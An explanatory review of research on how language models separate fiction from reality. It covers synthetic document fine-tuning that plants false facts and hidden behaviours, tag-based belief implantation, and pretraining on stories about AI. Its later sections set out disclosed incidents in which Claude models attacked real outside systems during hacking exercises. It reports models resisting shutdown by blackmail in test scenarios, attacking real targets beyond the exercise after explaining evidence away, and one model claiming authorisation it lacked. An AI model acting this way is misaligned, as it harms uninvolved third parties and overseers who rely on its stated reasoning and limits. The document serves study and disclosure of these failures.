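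Lampinen, Li, Shanahan and colleagues (2026) tested this view on the activations of Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on right and wrong answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was opposite day, the probe's classifications reversed, which suggested that it was detecting the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples added, so that it would identify the true answer in both cases.

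They then replayed conversations that other models had written, as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the improved probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, but its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

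A single account of the world shouldn't reverse when the speaker changes, so this result is good evidence for role play. But we wouldn't expect a model that built a new world for every text to keep its scientific facts intact while discussing chakras. The two results are consistent if most facts are shared across roles and only those specific to a role change, as a reader of Sherlock Holmes assumes that the Thames still runs through London.

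Stories had much less effect than conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's outputs on questions about the story hardly changed. On the one-frame view, the label "story" kept the contents separate from claims about the real world. On the role-play view, the assistant had finished its story and was answering as itself again. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but on either one, an explicit frame protected the model's judgements, and the chakra conversation had no such frame.

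Ying and colleagues also told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted its false statements as honest because the user had asked for them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a probe that followed literal truth would score close to 0 under these labels, and one that followed the demands of the role would score close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they followed neither. This poses a difficulty for reading a model's view of reality from a single direction.

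Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't show that the direction influences what a model says. The conversations changed the largest Gemma model most and the smallest hardly at all, so there is little reason to expect size alone to make a model's account of the world more stable. The results so far fit a default frame better than either extreme. A model ordinarily answers from a broadly accurate account of the real world, but a conversation can replace parts of that account even when nothing in the text marks the replacement as fiction.

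## What training on invented documents does to beliefs and conduct

A conversation can change a language model's account of the world only while that conversation is in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so what the model learns carries over into every later conversation. Safety researchers make use of this. For example, to test whether auditors can detect a hidden flaw in a model, they need a model with a known flaw, and they often make one by training it on documents about things that never happened.

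### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on generated documents that assume a chosen claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
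2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They train the target model to predict the next token in all of this, much as in its original training, but don't score it on predicting the tag.

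A typical run used 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the new fact when it wasn't relevant. For example, a model trained on a false story about a drug might mention the drug to someone who wanted career advice.

In this experiment, the apparent source of a claim made little difference to how strongly models believed it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known institutions, believable invented ones or nobody in particular, and the models believed it equally in each case. Making the documents more realistic, for instance by removing leftover placeholders for names, strengthened belief much less than making them consistent and direct.

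### How deep the belief goes

A model might repeat the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested models in three ways on 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities.

First, they gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models trained on the documents used most of the false facts, even in tasks where doing so took several steps of reasoning.

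The researchers then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four rounds. Most implanted beliefs survived all of this. When the false fact was only in the prompt, models also used it in their reasoning, but often abandoned it when challenged. More time to think didn't help the trained models much to reject the false fact, and one noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

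Finally, they applied probes to the model's activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true, and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, detected most of them. It missed only plausible claims about events, including all claims about events dated after the model's original training data ended.

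The probe may have detected implanted beliefs by picking up the style of the documents, which used words like "surprising" more than ordinary web pages do, so a detectable belief isn't necessarily shallow. But the stricter probe also relied partly on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so models may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions, even while answering as if they were true.

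Beliefs in the absurd facts were the least stable. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. When asked to criticise a text stating the same law, it called the law false. It had evidently kept both versions, and the question determined which one it used.

### Reality drift

These tests measure how firmly a model holds the implanted fact, but not what happens to the rest of its world model. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that the training can also make a model treat unrelated fictional or invented things as real, an effect the paper calls reality drift.

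Researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves or bringing up animal welfare, using invented evaluation reports, company messages and news articles that described the behaviour. The documents mention invented companies, people and AI models. After training, a model should treat those as real, because the documents present them that way, but its other beliefs should stay the same.

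To check this, they used three groups of names that had nothing to do with the documents:

- real entities, such as Princess Diana and penicillin
- fictional entities that the model already knew from stories, such as the Millennium Falcon
- made-up entities that the researchers had invented, such as the drug tavoxidine

They gave the model text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of each possible next word. The score for an entity $e$ is

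$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

averaged over several wordings. Subtracting the average score of the made-up entities from that of the real ones gives the separation between the two groups. A perfect model would score 100 points, and one that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.

The model Qwen3-14B had a separation of 87 points before training and an average of 31 points across the four hidden behaviours afterwards. Its score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and its score for the Tyrell Corporation, which makes the androids in *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. Training therefore raised the scores of even familiar fiction, although the model had presumably read many texts that identify Harry Potter as a character in a novel.

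Judging by these completions, the model had become too credulous. Real entities still scored about 90% after training, while made-up ones had risen to 59%. Nutter and colleagues also trained probes on unrelated true and false statements, then applied them to statements that the entities exist. The probes' score for real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. The gap between the two groups narrowed on both measures, but in the completions this was because made-up entities scored higher, and in the probes it was mainly because real ones scored lower.

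Each method has a weakness. The probes were imprecise even before training, when they separated the groups by only 30 points. The completions could partly reflect a new habit of answering "real", which would affect the made-up entities most because the real ones were already near the top of the scale. But that habit wouldn't explain the probes' result, so the model probably did lose some of its ability to tell the groups apart.

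### Less consistent preferences

The same training also weakened the model's preferences. Nutter and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from a fixed set of 500 items. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each item a utility and uses the utilities to predict how often the model would choose item $x$ over item $y$, written $P(x\succ y)$. Their measure of consistency is the average strength of preference over all pairs:

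$$D=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2P(x\succ y)-1|\,\big]$$

Suppose the items include a cleaner river and a new sports hall. If the model picks the river nine times in ten, the pair contributes 0.8. If it picks each equally often, or always picks whichever comes first, the pair contributes nothing. The measure doesn't depend on which item the model prefers, so a model that picked the sports hall nine times in ten would score the same.

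Qwen3-14B scored 65 out of 100 before training and 33 afterwards. This means the model chose the favoured item in a pair about 83% of the time before training and about 67% afterwards, where 50% would be chance. It might have become more erratic or more indifferent. In either case, training a model this way to study its motives also makes those motives harder to find.

### Training earlier, or tagging the documents

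Developers make an assistant by first training a base model on a huge body of text, then using post-training to teach it to follow instructions and behave well. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on synthetic documents because post-training is expensive to repeat. Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from this added training interfering with post-training.

Their remedy, which they call grafting, is to train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the finished assistant. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights of the two models and $\Delta$ is the change, then

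$$\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side describes a base model that has learned from the documents and then received the existing post-training. This only approximates the full process, because the updates made in real post-training would have depended on the changed weights.

| Qwen3-14B, average over four hidden behaviours | Before training | Trained as an assistant | Trained as a base model, then grafted |
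| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for entities in the documents | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Real minus made-up entities | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Real minus fictional entities | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Preference consistency | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Strength of the trained behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

Grafting avoided much of the drift but made the trained behaviour weaker. Qwen3-14B kept about 80% of the increase in the behaviour that direct training produced, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B kept only about a third. A separate experiment with five false facts tested whether grafting does less damage simply because it changes the model less. The researchers stopped direct training once the model believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted model did. The directly trained model still had a separation of only 60 points, compared with 80 for the grafted model.

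The timing of the training seems to matter most. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-3-32B from different stages of its development on the documents, then added each resulting change to the final assistant. The assistant's separation was 72 points on its own and 70 with the change learned before post-training, but it fell to between 42 and 49 with changes learned during or after post-training. The researchers also trained a Qwen base model on synthetic documents and then gave it a modest amount of post-training. Its score for made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model that hadn't seen the documents. Invented documents therefore don't always damage a model's ability to distinguish what is real. Post-training may teach a model to answer questions about existence carefully, and later training on documents may undo some of that.

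Tagging is a simpler remedy. A tag at the start of each document lets the model learn that this sort of text follows the tag, so training is less likely to change how it handles everything else. The tag works a little like the brackets Cosmides and Tooby describe. For Qwen3-14B trained as an assistant, tags lowered the average score of fictional entities from 52% to 26%, and of made-up ones from 59% to 28%. A good part of the drift remained, since the untrained model's separation of 87 points means it can't have scored made-up entities above 13%. Nutter and colleagues are therefore a little generous in saying that tags largely remove the drift.

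Tags also reduced the increase in the trained behaviour by about a third. Slocum's group had found that their tag kept models from bringing up the implanted fact needlessly, with little loss of belief. The results may differ because a hidden behaviour has to appear without prompting, which a tag discourages.

### A model that believes whatever a tag contains

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a tag for the opposite purpose. They tried to train one model to believe any statement placed inside the tag in its prompt, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for every set of facts.

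The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts on subjects from astronomy to cooking, with several hundred documents for each. Every training example began with a fact inside the tag, followed by a document that assumed it was true. They added some true facts so that the model wouldn't associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary conversations so that it would behave normally when the tag was absent.

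Then they put new false facts in the tag and asked questions. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. For the original Qwen3-8B, 9% of answers to simple questions counted as belief. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts raised the rate by about ten percentage points.

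The trained model supported what the tag contained by inventing details and dismissing the true account as outdated. Marsh's readers also tended to think they had always known false information they had just read in a story, but here the researchers were trying to produce that mistake. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its trainers want, to stop the model from citing the tag. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could have taught the model to hide the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

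The beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. After two rebuttals from the user, the model trained with tags still held the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it usually cited the prompt when it did. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It seems to have treated the tag as an instruction, so the method may work less well on more capable models.

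To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in the middle of the network would affect the final output and lists the words they would make most likely. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model processed a false statement in the tag, the average count was 0.53, compared with 0.01 for a true statement. In the trained model, it was 0.01 for both.

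This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally treating what it read as false. But training had also reduced the lens's reading for false statements elsewhere in the prompt from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods in prompts generally. The readings also didn't predict which facts the model would give up under pressure, at least before the reinforcement learning.

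Sutradhar and Roger repeated the "real or fictional?" test without a fact in the prompt, using a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between scores for real and invented entities was 0.94 in the original model and 0.84 in the model trained with tags, and averaged 0.62 across models that were each trained on one false fact without tags. Here too, scores for real entities hardly changed, while the average score for invented ones rose from 0.01 to 0.12 with tags and 0.34 without.

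Reality drift affected famous fiction much less than in Nutter's experiments. Even in the models trained without tags, characters and places from well-known stories averaged only 0.06. It is hard to say why, because the documents in this experiment taught a single false fact instead of a hidden behaviour and the model was also smaller. Reality drift evidently varies a lot with the content of the documents and the training method.

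Believing a statement about the world is also different from acting on a statement about oneself. The researchers placed Qwen3.6-27B, trained with tags and reinforcement learning, in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the mailbox was a real company account. The difference is too small to show that the added fact had an effect.

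### How texts about AI change what an AI does

Training documents can influence a model's conduct more directly by describing how AI systems behave. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers wouldn't want, for instance by deceiving them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about misaligned AI makes it more likely to act that way.

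Researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were also given generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The generated documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

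The researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions whose scenarios the added documents covered | Other questions |
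| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions they hadn't been written for. The harm from bad examples is harder to judge, because a model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model was closer to guessing. Models that received the bad examples only at the end of this training chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, which is stronger evidence of harm because it is well above chance.

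Post-training narrowed these differences without removing them. When Tice and colleagues also told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout did better than the ordinary one, choosing badly 21% of the time. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later, but models given the bad examples late were still worse than the ordinary one. In all these tests, the models chose between two written options, which mostly measures what a model predicts an AI would do.

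Anthropic has applied the same idea to its own models. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In their view, when the model met an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, it treated the prompt as the opening of a story and continued it as stories about AI often do. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the prompt gave it a different name, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the character of Claude.

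Kutasov and colleagues generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of them, followed by ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model that had only the transcripts. The stories considerably reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger set that also included documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the researchers report that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning. In related work, Anthropic trained models before alignment training to understand the specification of their intended behaviour, and says this made the later training generalise better.

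The benefits don't always last so well. Nutter's group tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on constitutional documents before post-training. Before post-training, this model never resorted to blackmail, while a similar model without the documents did so 19% of the time. After post-training with reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 32.5% for the model trained on the documents and 45% for the comparison model. When Nutter's group instead added the effect of the documents to the comparison model after its post-training, the rate was 0.2%. Post-training had apparently removed much of the documents' effect.

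Good results in blackmail scenarios are also limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted with fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

### Whether knowing that a story is fiction would help

Kutasov's group trained a model on clearly fictional stories, and the stories still changed how it behaved. This suggests that stories can affect a model without convincing it that their events happened, so a model that could perfectly recognize fiction might still be influenced by both good and bad stories about AI. The group compared training with and without the stories, so we can't tell whether the same texts would have worked better without signs that they were fiction.

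If a story about a flooded school is labeled as fiction, readers know not to look for the school on a map, but they may still take its caretaker as an example of how to behave in a flood. People often model themselves on characters they know are invented. The effect may be stronger for a language model, because post-training teaches it to produce the words of a particular character, the assistant. A story about an AI assistant is evidence about what such a character does next, whether or not anyone believes the story.

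Tice and colleagues got much worse results from fiction than from their main documents. They tried rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous being that they later told the model to play. They point out that many of the stories' tokens described scenery and plot, and that the stories seldom involved the kind of high-stakes choices in the test. Their models were also small. The more successful documents included some science fiction, so a fictional label alone probably doesn't explain the poor results.

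A model that kept fiction and reality entirely separate would still have to infer which one it was in. If it couldn't tell, it would average over the two, like the video model that can't distinguish a film stunt from a real jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts AIs will resort to blackmail in 60% of stories and 2% of real cases. If it gives the two cases equal probability, its chance of blackmailing someone is 31%. Better stories that lowered the 60% to 10% would reduce that chance to 6%. Keeping the original stories but improving the model's judgement, so that it gave only a 5% probability to being in a story, would reduce it to about 5%.

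Training a model on better stories helps even when it mistakes a real office for a fictional one, but only if the stories teach conduct that carries over to the situation at hand. Improving its ability to tell fiction from reality helps whatever the stories contain. However, a real situation can closely resemble the start of a thriller, and a model that wrongly concludes it is in one will act as a character in a thriller would.

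## Models that took the real world for a simulation

A model can mistake its real situation for an invented one because of something as ordinary as the date. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3, a model Google was about to release, what day it was. Gemini kept responding that it was still 2024, and when he showed it news articles, it responded that he had faked them. He had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the same news and accepted the date.

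Searching didn't always help. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. It gave the right name, but in its reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before answering) it distrusted the search results because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. "That screams alternate reality or satire to me," it wrote. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the year was a fictional setting. In another case it suspected that its search results were simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled them. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main harm was wasted reasoning, but an agent that acts on such a conclusion can do much more damage.

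### Why a training cutoff makes the present look invented

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends. For Gemini 3 this was around the start of 2025, so nearly everything it had read about events in 2026 was a forecast, a novel or a hypothetical scenario. A predictor that tracks genre will learn that dates after the cutoff are a sign of fiction or speculation. This rule works well on the training text but fails once the model is in use, because real events then have dates after the cutoff too.

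Suppose a company releases a model ten months after its cutoff and people use it for a year. Every real conversation then takes place between 10 and 22 months after the cutoff. When the model sees a late date, the odds that its situation is real are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{late date})}{P(\text{staged}\mid\text{late date})}=\frac{P(\text{late date}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{late date}\mid\text{staged})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{staged})}$$

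Any real situation a model meets while in use has a late date, so the numerator of the first fraction on the right is 1. A staged situation could have any date, so the denominator is at most 1. A late date therefore can't make staging more likely, and it makes staging less likely if some staged situations have earlier dates. A model could work this out from the fact that somebody is using it, but nothing in the training text about 2026 would prompt it to.

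There is little public evidence on whether Google's later versions still make this mistake, but other companies' models do. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* reported that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic deployed in June 2026, took a system clock showing 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. The model was on the real internet at the time, preparing to publish harmful software.

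### Exercises with a live connection

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. It often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, as it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

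The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models hadn't escaped from anything, and Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, on this point. The prompts didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests.

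In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers the three incidents in detail, using the records of what each model read, wrote and did.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
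| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognized a real company | Broke into an outside company's system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account |

The assessment also disclosed a fourth case. In January 2026 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside system. It assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Only 1% of its reasoning raised the possibility that the machines weren't part of the exercise.

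### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about the 30th of its 1,881 actions, and soon decided to publish its software on a public registry. At action 81 it noted that the registry "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Its reasons were the date and that it didn't recognize the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, though those organisations were genuine.

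The model never seriously returned to the question. When real security companies' scanners installed the software, it took them for scripted actors. It also took hundreds of actions trying to open an account on the registry, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number, which an exercise is unlikely to require.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1% (three results). It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%. Excluding that 27% raises the 1% to only about 1.5%, so the results it didn't comment on don't explain the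 gap.

But the copies had the advantage of not having read the prompt, and somebody with good reason to believe they are in a simulation should interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the prompt made a simulation a thousand times more likely than not, and that each result was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a replica. Ten independent results would outweigh the prompt, since $2^{10}=1024$, and the run contained far more than ten. The results weren't independent, because one very good replica could have produced them all, so the evidence that the internet was real would have built up more slowly. However, the prompt had also ruled out internet access, so finding something that looked like the internet should have made Mythos 5 trust the prompt less.

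Anthropic also cut off the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By about action 250, the rate had fallen to 15%. It was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

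Its answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or cut back its actions in 7% of these cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated. Once, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

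Even the lower figure wouldn't have justified going on. If we weigh the losses as we did for the flood call-out, continuing at a 5% chance that the target is real makes sense only if the harm of attacking a real target is less than 19 times the benefit of continuing against a simulated one. At 1%, the harm has to be less than 99 times the benefit. Continuing meant risking an attack on strangers who had nothing to do with the hacking exercise to get a better result in it.

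### What changed its words and what changed its actions

The most informative experiments used resampling. Researchers return to a point in the record, edit what the model has just read, and run the model from there many times to see whether it acts differently.

In some replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays whether it saw signs of reality, signs of simulation or neither. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

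The 88% shows that Mythos 5 could note the risk without becoming more cautious. The model may not have changed its conclusion, since it could write that something might be real and still rate that as very unlikely.

A blunt statement worked better. When the researchers added that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan. In 22% of replays, it instead searched for a simulated place to publish the software. The model apparently distinguished real targets from simulated ones, but changed its plan only when the text was unambiguous.

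Instructions also quickly became less effective. In another experiment, a message reminded the model that only systems named in its task were part of the exercise. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped in 90% of replays, but this fell to 55% after one more turn of its own activity and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this momentum. Each step the model takes on the assumption that the internet is fake adds text based on that assumption to what it reads next.

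Summaries can make this worse. To save space, software periodically replaces a model's record of a long task with a summary that the model writes. An inference such as "this must be simulated" can then enter the summary as fact, without the reasons for it, much as the parent in the earlier example lost track of having only imagined the flood. Summaries probably weren't the main cause in Mythos 5's case, because after the second summary in its run, it acknowledged possible harm more often than before, at first in about 40% of its answers.

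### Readings from inside the network

Since a model's written reasoning can leave things out, the researchers also examined its activations. They used a natural language autoencoder, which produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations represents, on 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the model was calling its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

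One of the more striking descriptions of the model's answers was that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Consistent signs of this kind appeared in only 4% of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. Anthropic points out that the phrase may only describe the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated and was likely to continue.

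The autoencoder can also produce false readings. To interpret the 19%, researchers would need the same measurement from a run in which the internet really was simulated. If the autoencoder labels many convincing simulations as real, the figure is weak evidence about hidden doubts. The readings are consistent with Mythos 5 being less sure than it wrote, but they wouldn't establish this without the other experiments.

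### A model that tested reality and drew the wrong conclusion

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, examined the question much more thoroughly. Partway through the exercise, the machine it was supposed to attack shut down on a timer. The model searched for it, found the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether what it had found was real.

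The model got mixed results. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete, sealed replica of the internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other competitors, and broke into one.

Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while the model itself had classified 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. Its reading was lopsided, but much less so than Mythos 5's. When the researchers replayed the period, the model made the same mistake 75% of the time, again concluding that it was in a simulation. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it at least partly conceded this in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its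 conclusion and said the internet was real.

Later in the run, the model recognized the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise and stopped. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. If every ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same mistaken assumption lay behind every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

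The model's statements about what was real clearly affected its actions. It stopped every time the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and it never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

Another experiment suggests why the model so readily believed in a replica. The researchers changed the instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Without that option, even when it had unambiguous evidence that a target was real, it just looked for another that might be simulated. A model that has to keep looking for something it is allowed to attack will eventually find something it can mistake for a legitimate target.

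### A model that knew its target was real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the secret information on the intended target, it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. The model recognized that the company's website and the users in its database were real, but attacked it anyway. Four runs of the exercise ended in attacks on this company.

When the researchers stopped the transcript and questioned Opus 4.7, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was itself authorised to access the system. It usually reasoned that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company, since the exercise network could reach it. But when they asked how likely the various possibilities were, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company was unrelated to the exercise, which is a very high risk of attacking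 an innocent party.

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect. With an official record showing that the company had existed for years, the model engaged with it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked the model exactly who had given it permission, it always answered that it had none.

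An agent can therefore correctly represent its surroundings as real and still treat them as part of a game. The label "part of the exercise" had much the same effect on Opus 4.7 as "simulated" had on Mythos 5, because each removed the usual reason not to attack. Better detection of reality wouldn't have helped Opus 4.7, which needed to check who owned the system.

### The same behaviour in a British test

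The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. Ciaran Martin, founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents involved different failures. AISI had connected its exercises to the internet on purpose, while Anthropic's were connected by accident. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting harmful code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

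Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainer as a "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting this would have stopped the model. The researchers replaced misleading words like this one in the summary the model was working from, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet.

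With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it went back to its task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, so its answers were evidently a poor guide to what it would do. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

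The researchers also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and counted 15 kinds of bad argument in its answers. In 90% of the answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date. In around 1%, it treated independent websites' agreement about the date as a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement is evidence against a simulation.

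Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the maintainer was real, so most of the good arguments supported that conclusion and any model that got the answer wrong would need bad ones. A fairer test would include simulated people, to see whether the model also uses bad arguments to conclude that they are real.

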